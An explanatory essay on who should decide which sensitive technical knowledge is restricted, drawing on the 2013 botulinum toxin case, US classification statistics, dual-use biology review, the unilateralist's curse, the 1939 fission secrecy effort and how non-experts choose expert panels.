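# Who decides which knowledge is restricted: choosing and checking the gatekeepers of sensitive technical work

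## What a restriction regime does and who runs it

A restriction regime is a standing set of rules and people that limits who may learn, publish or use certain knowledge. Governments run these regimes for military secrets and sensitive technology, funders and universities for parts of biology, and AI companies now for some of what their models can do. Every regime needs gatekeepers, the people or bodies with the power to restrict a piece of knowledge or decide who may have it.

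In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health, following up a case of infant botulism, found a bacterium that made what looked like a new botulinum toxin, the first in more than forty years. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the antitoxins the team tried did not stop this one. The toxin's gene sequence would help other laboratories develop a treatment, but it might also help someone make the toxin before a treatment existed. The researchers consulted several federal agencies, which approved publication as long as the sequence was left out, according to The Scientist's *Secret Botulism Paper Published*. The journal waived its rule that authors deposit sequences in a public database, and planned to add the data once an antitoxin existed. Scientific American contrasted this sharply with the influenza scientists who had tried two years earlier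 to publish how they made H5N1 bird flu spread among ferrets.

A licensed antitoxin already existed, and in 2015 scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that it blocked the toxin completely in mice and in cultured nerve cells. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and its sequence had been public for months by then, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The alarm still had some basis, because existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they do the reference toxins, according to a later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*.

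### Rule-writers, gatekeepers and admitted persons

It is hard to say who decided the California case, because the researchers proposed the omission, the agencies made it a condition, and the journal made an exception to its rules to allow it. In a standing regime, it helps to distinguish three jobs that people often confuse: writing the rules, deciding cases under them, and working with the restricted material. People who only work with the material are admitted persons. A gatekeeper has given them access, but they have no power to decide for anyone else.

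The philosopher Thomas Douglas draws part of this distinction in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). He defines the dual-use problem as the choice whether to create or spread knowledge that could serve good and bad ends, when the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether doing so is permissible. That choice can concern a single study or a general policy, such as whether to censor journals at all, and it falls on editors, policymakers and governments as well as scientists. Writing a good policy takes different skills from judging a single manuscript well.

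In the United States, the rule-writer is often the president. Executive Order 13526 governs classified information, and Executive Order 14292 underlies the current biology policy. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order on AI cybersecurity and the deployment of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, according to *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026). The gatekeepers under the classification order are the original classification authorities, officials who can initially declare information secret. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations of this authority for fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) puts the number of admitted persons, those eligible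 for access to classified information, at 4.2 million in 2019. Although the figures come from different years, they imply on the order of 2,500 admitted persons per gatekeeper.

Confusing the two groups causes practical problems because they need different qualities. A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may be trusted with classified information. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) describes how more than 100 US departments and agencies take part in producing these findings, through an investigation, a ruling on its results and then continuous monitoring. Throughout, the agencies assess whether the person is trustworthy, not whether he or she could tell a dangerous result from a harmless one. Conversely, someone who is excellent at judging manuscripts may be very bad at keeping secrets.

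The line between gatekeepers and the people they admit also blurs in practice. Cleared staff may classify "derivatively", which means they carry the secrecy over when they summarise or reuse secret material in a new document. They are supposed to follow guides written by officials with original classification authority. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of these guides in fiscal year 2024 and found eight deficient in some respect. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or were so weakly worded that the decision fell to whoever was using the guide. When that happens, an admitted person becomes a gatekeeper without being appointed as one. At one agency, the inspectors also found four officials who had original classification authority but had not used it in nearly 15 years.

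### Over-restriction and under-restriction

A gatekeeper can go wrong in two directions. Over-restriction is withholding what should circulate; under-restriction is releasing what should be withheld.

With hindsight, withholding the toxin sequence was over-restriction. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that limiting access to the toxin and its sequence also severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. The stated reason for secrecy was that no treatment existed. If the California team had been right about the danger, the delay in developing one would have done more harm, because the world would have badly needed it.

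Under-restriction is easy to define but hard to identify in a real case. In 2001, Australian researchers working on mouse control reported that mousepox virus with one added immune-system gene killed mice vaccinated against it. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people worried that the same change might help smallpox overcome its vaccine. Critics thought the paper only added to the danger. According to Lewis and colleagues, its defenders replied that another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the consequences, and some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Whether publication was an error or a service depends on how one weighs a misuse that has not happened against a warning that some people used.

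Of the two errors, over-restriction is the one that usually goes unnoticed. When a released secret leads to an attack, there are victims, and investigators can often trace the source. When a gatekeeper withholds something harmless, an experiment never happens or a treatment arrives late, and the people who would have done the work don't know what they are missing, so they have nothing specific to complain about. The US Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy made this point in 1997, describing secrecy as a form of regulation in which "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation". Its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, said in testimony kept online by the Federation of American Scientists that ordinary regulations are public and follow procedures Congress laid down in 1946, whereas under secrecy "the citizen does not even know that he or she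 is being regulated".

The toxin case came to light because the restriction was unusual. The journal announced the gap in the paper, so other botulism researchers knew what to ask for. If the agencies had classified the whole finding, the mistake might have stood for decades. Openly published rules also help outsiders spot mistakes, up to a point. When the US government issued its new biology policy in July 2026, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) could immediately object that the categories were broad enough to impede work on infectious disease, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But no society can identify a particular vaccine that was never developed because of the rules.

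Under-restriction can also stay hidden, for instance when someone in a foreign weapons programme reads a paper. But the imbalance still gives gatekeepers a reason to restrict too much, because a leak is more likely to end a career than an unnecessary secret is. Someone therefore has to look for over-restriction deliberately. The Information Security Oversight Office checks whether documents are classified too high or too low. It found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 documents it reviewed in fiscal year 2024. However, the most common fault was a missing list of sources, so the figure is a poor measure of how much was classified unnecessarily.

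### Why competent judges are few, interested and hard to check

Finding better people does not remove the main difficulty in running such a regime, which arises in three steps.

To judge how dangerous a piece of knowledge is, a gatekeeper has to understand it. For the toxin, that meant understanding how antitoxins recognise it, how potent the tested antitoxin was, how hard it would be to get from a sequence to a weapon, and who might try. Few people understand all of that. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) records the view of Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan that neither journal editors nor their reviewers are properly trained to recognise such research. Tim Stearns of Stanford thought that relatively few practising scientists had the background either. People also tend to know either the science or the threat, but not both.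 Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, told the same inquiry that researchers' enthusiasm inflates the benefits they see in their work, while ignorance of what adversaries are doing leads them to discount the risk. They thought the problem might be milder at places like Sandia, where researchers already work inside a restricted system and most can see fuller threat information.

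The few people who know enough to judge the risk usually have a stake in the decision. Authors want to publish, and universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished work. A laboratory that holds the only sample of a new toxin is tempted to keep its work secret, because that gives it a head start on other researchers. Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the US government's advisory board on biosecurity, praised the California team for seeing the risk and acting on it. In the same commentary, quoted by CIDRAP, he wrote that "it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives". The department answered that the situation was unusual and that, with no immediate threat, it had chosen to proceed carefully. That may well be the full explanation, but outsiders had no way to check it.

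Restriction also keeps outsiders from checking the test result that justified it. While the California laboratory kept both the sequence and the strain, no one could independently confirm that the toxin was new or dangerous, or work out how to protect the public if it was. The CDC waited two years for the strain, according to KRCU Public Radio's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California team got its original result because it used an older military antitoxin that was less potent than the licensed one. If she is right, another laboratory with the strain and a different antitoxin could have caught the problem early.

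One option is to give a few more people access. Keim argued that the team could have shared the sequence confidentially under the agreements laboratories already use for exchanging materials. To guard against abuse by competitors, a third party without a conflict of interest could hold such data, or a sunset clause could force its eventual release. A year later, in July 2016, Philip Campbell of the journal *Nature* told the National Academies committee that distributing findings to selected recipients was impractical. He asked who would hold the data, what criteria would determine access, who would decide, and how a university would keep the data confidential. Keim had already pointed out that hospitals and banks protect sensitive information every day. Keim's argument is stronger, since Campbell's questions have answers. But each answer creates another gatekeeper, and every additional reader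 who could catch a mistake could also leak the data.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, July 2026) requires the lead researcher to state in writing whether a proposed project is, or could become, "dangerous gain-of-function" research (roughly, work that makes a biological agent more harmful). If it might, a committee at the researcher's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members who know the field and have no conflict of interest. A single independent body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the funding agency decides.

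The process still starts with the grant applicant, because the applicant knows the project best, and the institution that would receive the money picks the first reviewers. The drafters evidently saw the weakness in this, because they require funding agencies to recheck the researchers' statements and allow the independent body to audit up to a quarter of the "no danger" statements each year. Those audits would guard against under-restriction by looking for danger that researchers missed, but they would not detect harmless projects that researchers had dropped for fear of the rules.

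### Four regimes

Four kinds of regime supply most of the evidence on how restriction works in practice.

Under state classification, officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its release could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Only people with a security clearance may access it.

Export controls limit the transfer of listed technology abroad and its release to foreign nationals at home. In the United States, the State Department runs the rules for arms, and the Commerce Department runs a broader set that covers most listed pathogens. Both sets make exceptions for published research, and neither covers an exchange between two US citizens inside the country, however dangerous its content.

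Dual-use review in biology covers legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. Researchers, their institutions and their funders review the work before it is funded, and journals sometimes review it again before publication.

In an access programme for AI models, a company blocks certain capabilities for ordinary users, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, and opens them to users it has vetted. The company writes the rules, decides cases and chooses whom to admit, though the US government intervened in June 2026 with an order on the models of one developer, Anthropic.

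## Deciding who holds the authority: scientists, institutions, companies, governments or an independent board

In those four regimes, officials, funders or companies have the final say. Ethicists who write about dual-use research place the options on a spectrum from the researcher's own judgement to full government control.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether work may go ahead | Who decides whether results may come out |
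|---|---|---|
| Individual scientists | The researcher | The researcher and the journal editor |
| Institutions | A committee at the institution | At universities, the researcher and the editor; elsewhere, the employer |
| Institutions under licence | The same committee, but only in licensed laboratories with vetted and trained staff | As above |
| Independent authority | Local committees for routine cases, the authority for hard ones | The authority |
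| Government | Officials, perhaps after local screening | Officials |

Companies have no row of their own because this scheme developed around university biology, where they appear only as employers. They need separate treatment now that some control access to technology they also sell.

### What each candidate knows and stands to gain

The case for leaving the decision to scientists is that the people who did the work understand it best, nearly all of them mean well, and science moves faster when researchers choose their own questions and publish the answers. According to the National Academies, the US National Research Council broadly accepted this case in 2004, when it endorsed letting the scientific community govern publication itself.

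Scientists can understand the work without understanding its danger. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, point out that judging the danger may require classified information that ordinary scientists cannot see. In the mousepox case, virologists could estimate whether the same change would work in smallpox, but they could not know whether anyone hostile had smallpox, because governments kept secret what they knew about old Soviet weapons stocks. Scientists and editors also have careers and journals to protect. A federal advisory board cleared a 2005 paper on rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus, and the editor-in-chief of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

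Briefing scientists on the threat would make them less ignorant of it, but it would also increase the number of admitted persons and leave scientists' career interest unchanged. Some scientists have said that misuse is not their business. Douglas quotes the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, who said in response to a story about cruise missiles that the misuse of knowledge was "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". Douglas answers that knowledge is a tool, and that we expect a maker of other tools, such as weapon parts or cleaning chemicals that can go into illegal drugs, to think about who will buy them. He separates Guillemin's view from the view that the state should leave scientists free. Someone can oppose all censorship and still think researchers must weigh misuse. A regime that leaves the decision to scientists depends on them weighing it.

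A university committee includes people who did not write the paper, and it knows the university's laboratories better than any ministry does. It can also adapt quickly, whereas laws and formal oversight struggle to keep up with the science, according to *Limiting open science?*, a review of how laboratories govern dual-use research. But the university usually gains from the grant that funds the research under review. The same review also describes institutional decisions as highly subjective, varying with the reviewers' training, experience and tolerance of risk.

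Scientific bodies tend to favour self-regulation more than outsiders do. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, describes how the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, recommended national legislation, while the national science academy and the German Research Foundation wanted science to regulate itself through research ethics committees. Salloch thinks professional self-governance is inadequate. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, which draws lessons for Australia from American experience, attribute scientists' preference for self-regulation to ordinary interest, as most interest groups share it. They would leave publication decisions to scientists and require independent review as a condition of federal funding. This division is sensible because a funder can refuse a grant before the research produces anything that could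 leak. Government licences for laboratories, with background checks and compulsory training, go further by controlling who has access to a pathogen, but they don't address dangerous manuscripts from licensed laboratories.

Companies know the technology they build better than anyone else. They see how customers use it and can cut off a customer the same day. Firms that make DNA to order already act as gatekeepers. *Limiting open science?* describes an industry consortium that has published protocols for screening customers and the sequences they order. One member, Twist Bioscience, had its screening audited by outsiders and shared the results with the other members.

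A company has a conflict of interest as a gatekeeper because it earns money from the customers it admits. It may also call a secret dangerous when the secret is merely valuable. Being blamed for a catastrophe could destroy a firm, which gives it a reason to avoid harms that investigators could trace back to it. But it can lose only what it owns, and a pandemic would cause other people far greater losses. Evans and colleagues expect private firms to become a significant driver of dual-use research, and they call the regulation of such work an important unresolved issue.

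The case for letting governments decide is that they have intelligence about who might attack, a duty to protect the public, and the power to compel. Evans and colleagues accept this for extreme cases. They argue that if a laboratory found an easy way to make something as contagious and lethal as smallpox, only an absolutist about scientific freedom would let the laboratory decide whether to publish. But officials often lack the scientific expertise, they have the same reasons as other gatekeepers to restrict too much, and secrecy can also hide their own mistakes or weapons work. Evans and colleagues add that regulation affects more than the papers it stops, because researchers who cannot predict what a regulator will call dangerous also drop projects that were probably fine. Officials may also have political motives. In 2003, some at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress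 data on climate change.

They would let governments restrict knowledge but make it hard to do so. An office insulated from elections would decide. The most intrusive measures would have to pass the test that US courts apply to laws restricting speech for its content: the law must serve a compelling purpose, be narrowly drawn to fit it, and be the least restrictive way to achieve it. They also borrow a limit from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon on what may count as a danger. On Scanlon's view, a government may ban bomb-making instructions but not revolutionary pamphlets, even if both lead to violence, because people can accept the first ban without letting the state decide what they may believe. By the same reasoning, a government could restrict instructions for causing a pandemic but not inconvenient climate data. These limits would stop some political abuse, but they would not have helped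 much in the toxin case, where people agreed on what the danger was but were wrong about whether it was real.

An independent authority would try to avoid these problems by putting scientists, ethicists and security experts with clearances on one board. It would follow the law, but neither laboratories nor ministers could overrule its decisions. Together the members would understand both the science and the threat, and none would gain from the particular paper under review. Critics can object to the cost, and to the risk that researchers will avoid any subject where the board might forbid publication after years of work. A board would also not end the shortage of disinterested experts. But a member's general interest in the field is weaker than an author's interest in one paper, so the board has an advantage, provided that whoever appoints it does not simply pick allies.

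### Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Most of these arguments move from "they know best" to "they should decide", which the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate in Cato Unbound, he asked the economist Bryan Caplan, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some people know better but argues that this cannot by itself justify forcing others to obey. He thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to reasonable people generally.

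Caplan was unpersuaded. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he replied that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a different reply, from the philosopher Jason Brennan, that incompetence can be a reason to withhold power even if competence doesn't entitle anyone to it. The point about incompetence is more useful to a designer, who can require a minimum of knowledge from every gatekeeper and then choose among the qualified on other grounds.

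Estlund's point has less force on narrow technical questions. According to *Authority and Expertise*, people have reason to follow an expert only when doing so is easier than reliably working out the matter themselves. That condition is easily met when the question is whether an antitoxin neutralises a toxin, since outsiders can tell who the toxicologists are and an experiment can prove them wrong. But reasonable people would trust different experts, or none, on whether to accept a later treatment in exchange for a slightly lower risk of attack, and toxicologists have no special standing on that question. So a regime can let specialists settle the findings and still give the decision about the trade-off to someone whose authority comes from a public process.

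Emergencies look like a harder case for Estlund, but his *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) allows that there can be legitimate bosses. A fire officer has the authority to clear a burning laboratory because a law already gave the post that power, which lapses when the fire is out. A gatekeeper who holds back a gene sequence for a month while someone tests an antitoxin could have the same kind of authority if a public rule created it and set an end date. Urgency is a reason to let one person act before everyone has been heard, but it gives that person no claim to keep deciding once there is time to ask others.

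### How many people can release or block a result

A designer also has to decide how many people can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories hold the same harmful result, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the result gets out about 40% of the time, even though every laboratory means well and is usually right. With fifty laboratories, the chance that it gets out rises to about 92%.

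*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and gave the general formula. If *N* people each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The outcome depends on the most optimistic person in the group. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from auctions, which have the same structure. The winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

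Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite error. If any of ten people can block a safe result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the group will block it about 40% of the time. Majority voting nearly removes both problems. The chance that six or more of the ten are wrong at once is about three in a million, and the chance of a five-five split is about six in 100,000.

Those tiny numbers are right only if the voters make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty test in one case out of fifty, the majority is wrong at least 2% of the time, several thousand times more often than in the simple calculation. In the toxin case, a vote among the researchers, the agencies and the journal would have counted one laboratory's mistake several times.

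Careful people can also correct for the curse without voting, by considering what it would mean if they alone favoured release. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, the true values and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. Each person should then act only if the apparent benefit exceeds 0.54 when there are two people, or 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, emphasises this correction. The correction usually requires an estimate of how many others hold the result, which is hard to get under secrecy.

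Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks have often done good. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with security clearance, for example, would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection more strongly. One reply is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have favoured Ellsberg. A wider vote matters for restricted research too, because a vote limited to people able to produce a result excludes everyone who thought the work too dangerous to start. But although outsiders can vote on the rules, they can seldom vote on a particular case, because polling the public on a secret would reveal it.

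National law does not settle the matter either. If every country makes its own decision, the most permissive one decides for all.

### The physicists who censored themselves

Nuclear physicists faced this question in 1939. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the story from the participants' papers and from interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried for years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, he tried again with Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down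 an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought they should assume the danger was real.

By mid-March, the Columbia physicists and a Paris group under Frédéric Joliot had separately found that fission releases neutrons. Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold back papers the Columbia group had just sent to the *Physical Review*. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said he would abide by the majority and arranged for the journal to be asked to delay the papers.

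The scheme they offered other laboratories was well designed. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that it could work. The organisers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper.

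Joliot refused. His group had already published the fact that fission releases neutrons, and they thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Szilard had written in February that he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy, but weeks had passed without one. Fermi's letter, written two days after Szilard's, did not mention secrecy. The French also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. An American news service had added to this fear by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had got their result first. The French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Columbia then published as well, and on 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5,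 but the note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

One group undid an agreement that most of the others had accepted, much as the model predicts, although the French were protecting their own position as well as judging the common good. They also believed laboratories everywhere were working on the question, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

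The second attempt at secrecy went better. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design. Fermi and Herbert Anderson then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but George Pegram, who gave the Columbia group administrative support, eventually asked Fermi not to publish it. The US government's uranium committee left censorship to the physicists.

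In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without realizing its relevance to fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, the new chairman of a uranium subcommittee at the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee reviewed the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones and limited the rest to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. A Berkeley team discovered plutonium that December but did not publish the details until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021).

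Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked. He needed agreement in only one country, he held a post that editors recognised, and German troops were overrunning France. His system also caught papers whose authors saw no danger in them, just as the Berkeley physicists had seen none in theirs. Szilard had depended on hearing about a paper in time.

The effect of the secrecy is harder to establish. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon for themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker gives more weight to cost, arguing that German officials knew purer carbon might work but still preferred heavy water, the usual source of deuterium. Accounts of the earlier failure also differ. Weart traces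 official British interest to the French paper of April 1939, while Bostrom and colleagues credit Joseph Rotblat, who kept his own finding quiet until war broke out and then told his colleagues. Either way, disclosure helped to start a British project as well as a German one, so it is unclear whether the Allies would have gained from silence in 1939.

### What each choice commits a designer to

Anyone designing a system that leaves the decision to scientists has to give them information about threats and find out who else has similar results, because whoever is least worried will decide for everyone by publishing. Someone also has to compensate scientists for the credit they lose by not publishing. Szilard suggested a salary supplement for young physicists who gave up publication before they had established a reputation.

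Institutional committees need members who gain nothing from the grant. They also need a body above them that can overrule a lenient committee, or researchers will learn which universities approve work most easily. Companies need, at minimum, an outsider who can inspect whom they admit and whom they refuse, and order them to change those decisions. Without one, nobody can tell whether a company is refusing people out of caution or to protect its market.

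A government that controls sensitive research needs scientists on its staff, published categories of restricted work, and a way to appeal decisions to someone outside the agency. Its authority still ends at its border, so to keep a result secret it also has to know which foreign laboratories are close to the same result and have something to offer them before they publish.

An independent board needs legal power to bind both laboratories and ministers, and its members need clearances that no agency can withdraw because it dislikes a decision. The board also needs a voting rule. Because a released sequence cannot be recalled, there is reason to require more than a bare majority for release, but each extra vote required brings the board closer to giving every member a veto. Members should write down their judgements before they meet, and the board should have money to commission a second test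 when a case rests on one laboratory's result.

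## Appointing the people who decide

After a society decides which body may restrict knowledge, someone has to choose its members. A good gatekeeper understands the science, gains nothing from the decision, can see secret information about threats, notices what specialists overlook, and answers to someone for mistakes. Few people have all five qualities, because gaining one often means losing another. A virologist who can judge a manuscript has usually built a career in the field and has friends and rivals among the authors. A virologist cleared to read intelligence reports learns more about the threat but can no longer fully explain a decision in public. A member whom a minister can dismiss is accountable but less free to refuse what the minister wants.

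A board can spread these qualities over several people, provided that whoever appoints it knows what each seat is for.

### Five ways to fill a seat

The simplest method is to give the power to whoever holds a certain post. The White House used this method in its June 2026 order on frontier AI, which assigns several secretaries, acting through named agencies, to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. Everyone knows who is responsible, the officials already have access to intelligence, and a successor takes over without a gap. But people reach such posts for reasons other than skill at judging research, and busy officials pass the work to staff who weren't chosen as gatekeepers.

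A government can instead appoint individuals for the job. It can pick a microbiologist and a former intelligence officer, give both security clearances, and get a mix of expertise that no single post would supply. But it can also pick its friends, and one defence against this is to split the appointments among several people. The US president chooses five of the nine members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises on releasing old secrets, and congressional leaders of both parties choose the other four.

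When a profession nominates the members, the people choosing know who does good work, and researchers may accept a refusal more readily from their peers. But eminence in a field is a poor guide to skill at spotting misuse. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) said that EMBO's journals have professional editors and an appointed board that includes people who know about dual-use problems. Many other journals, she said, depend on volunteer academics who have little time and may know little about the subject. The larger weakness of professional nomination is that the nominators share the field's interest in publishing and will tend to suggest people who think as they do.

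Companies are attractive as gatekeepers because their staff have inside knowledge and can act quickly, but the company also pays and promotes those staff and can dismiss them. Keeping reviewers separate from the sales department and giving them fixed terms helps, but the company still chooses them.

Lay members, who come from outside the science, bring a broader perspective and give the public some reason to trust the decision. But they may not follow the technical argument, in which case they are likely to vote with whichever scientist sounds most certain.

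### How a non-expert can choose among experts

Ministers, judges and company directors who appoint experts are usually not experts themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how such a person could have good reason to trust one specialist over another. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and can use them to answer new questions. Reputation is not part of this definition. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

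Hearing experts argue helps a listener judge them, even when the listener cannot check their technical claims. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the listener has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can fake this. In secret work, the listener may never hear a real exchange, because the most likely critics often lack the clearance to read the case.

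Credentials and agreement among experts both depend on the judgment of other experts. A degree shows an outsider that examiners thought the holder had mastered the field's methods, and secrecy doesn't change that. But when the relevant skill exists only inside a closed programme, only colleagues in that programme can vouch for a candidate, and they may have trained the candidate.

Interests are easier to assess because the appointing official needs no technical knowledge. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Secrecy may hide a candidate's contracts from the public, but an official with the right clearances can demand a full list. That list would not reveal a bias that everyone in the field shares, such as Goldman's example of a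 research community that habitually overstates its evidence to attract funding.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others don't, and an outsider can see this without learning any astronomy.

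Restriction interferes with this kind of check because if a gatekeeper withholds a result, the prediction that it was dangerous may never be tested. In the botulinum case, the test came only after another laboratory obtained the strain. A gatekeeper who withholds everything can therefore appear to have a perfect record. To avoid this problem, an appointing authority could give candidates old cases whose outcomes are now known, with the names removed, and score their answers. Candidates would recognise famous cases, so the authority would need obscure ones, which should be plentiful in classified archives.

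Goldman adds that an outsider who has verified a few experts can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend. This makes the search much easier, but it also tends to fill a panel with people who learned the same things from the same teachers.

### Why a panel from one field adds little

If five reviewers each judge 70% of cases correctly and their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(5,*k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(5−*k*). Here C(5,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from five. Adding the chances for three, four and five gives 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

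Real panels fall in between. If the five think alike in half the cases and independently in the rest, they reach about 77%, slightly below the 78% for three fully independent reviewers.

Adding two outsiders may not help. If three of the five members share their errors, they win every vote, and the panel's accuracy stays at 70% however good the other two are. If only two members share their errors, accuracy rises to 78%. So a designer who wants outside views to affect decisions has to keep any one school of thought below a majority.

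By the same arithmetic, five independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time do better than five from one school who are each right 80% of the time and always agree. But independence can't fully make up for poor judgment. Five independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time reach only 68% together, which is worse than a single reviewer who is right 70% of the time.

Goldman reaches a related conclusion about how much weight an outsider should give to agreement between experts. If an outsider starts with even odds that a result is dangerous, and an expert who is right 70% of the time calls it dangerous, the odds become 7 to 3. A second, equally accurate and independent expert who agrees moves them to 49 to 9. In general, the second opinion multiplies the odds by the chance that the second expert would agree if the claim were true, divided by the chance of agreement if it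 were false. A second expert who is equally likely to follow the first in both cases leaves the odds unchanged.

The second expert's agreement counts if he or she ran a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none. A colleague from the same department can do that, and so can a lay member who asks hard questions. A lay member who always votes with the scientists provides no check on their judgment.

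In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to choose between them, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady and Goldman disagree about what an outsider may infer from agreement among experts. Their disagreement does not affect the voting figures, because people who make identical errors cast identical votes.

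### Recombinant DNA and the public members

In the 1970s, when researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, biologists and politicians argued over who should sit on a panel to decide which experiments could go ahead. Most of the argument was public because the panel would not be deciding which results to keep secret.

Paul Berg had joined the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to that of a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the hybrid into the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy it. *E. coli* also lives in the human intestine, so colleagues led by Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

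In 1974 a small group of American molecular biologists, including Paul Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone could assess the risks. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of the controversy, writes in his memoir that Berg and the other organisers also asked NIH to write guidelines. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974, according to its *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*.

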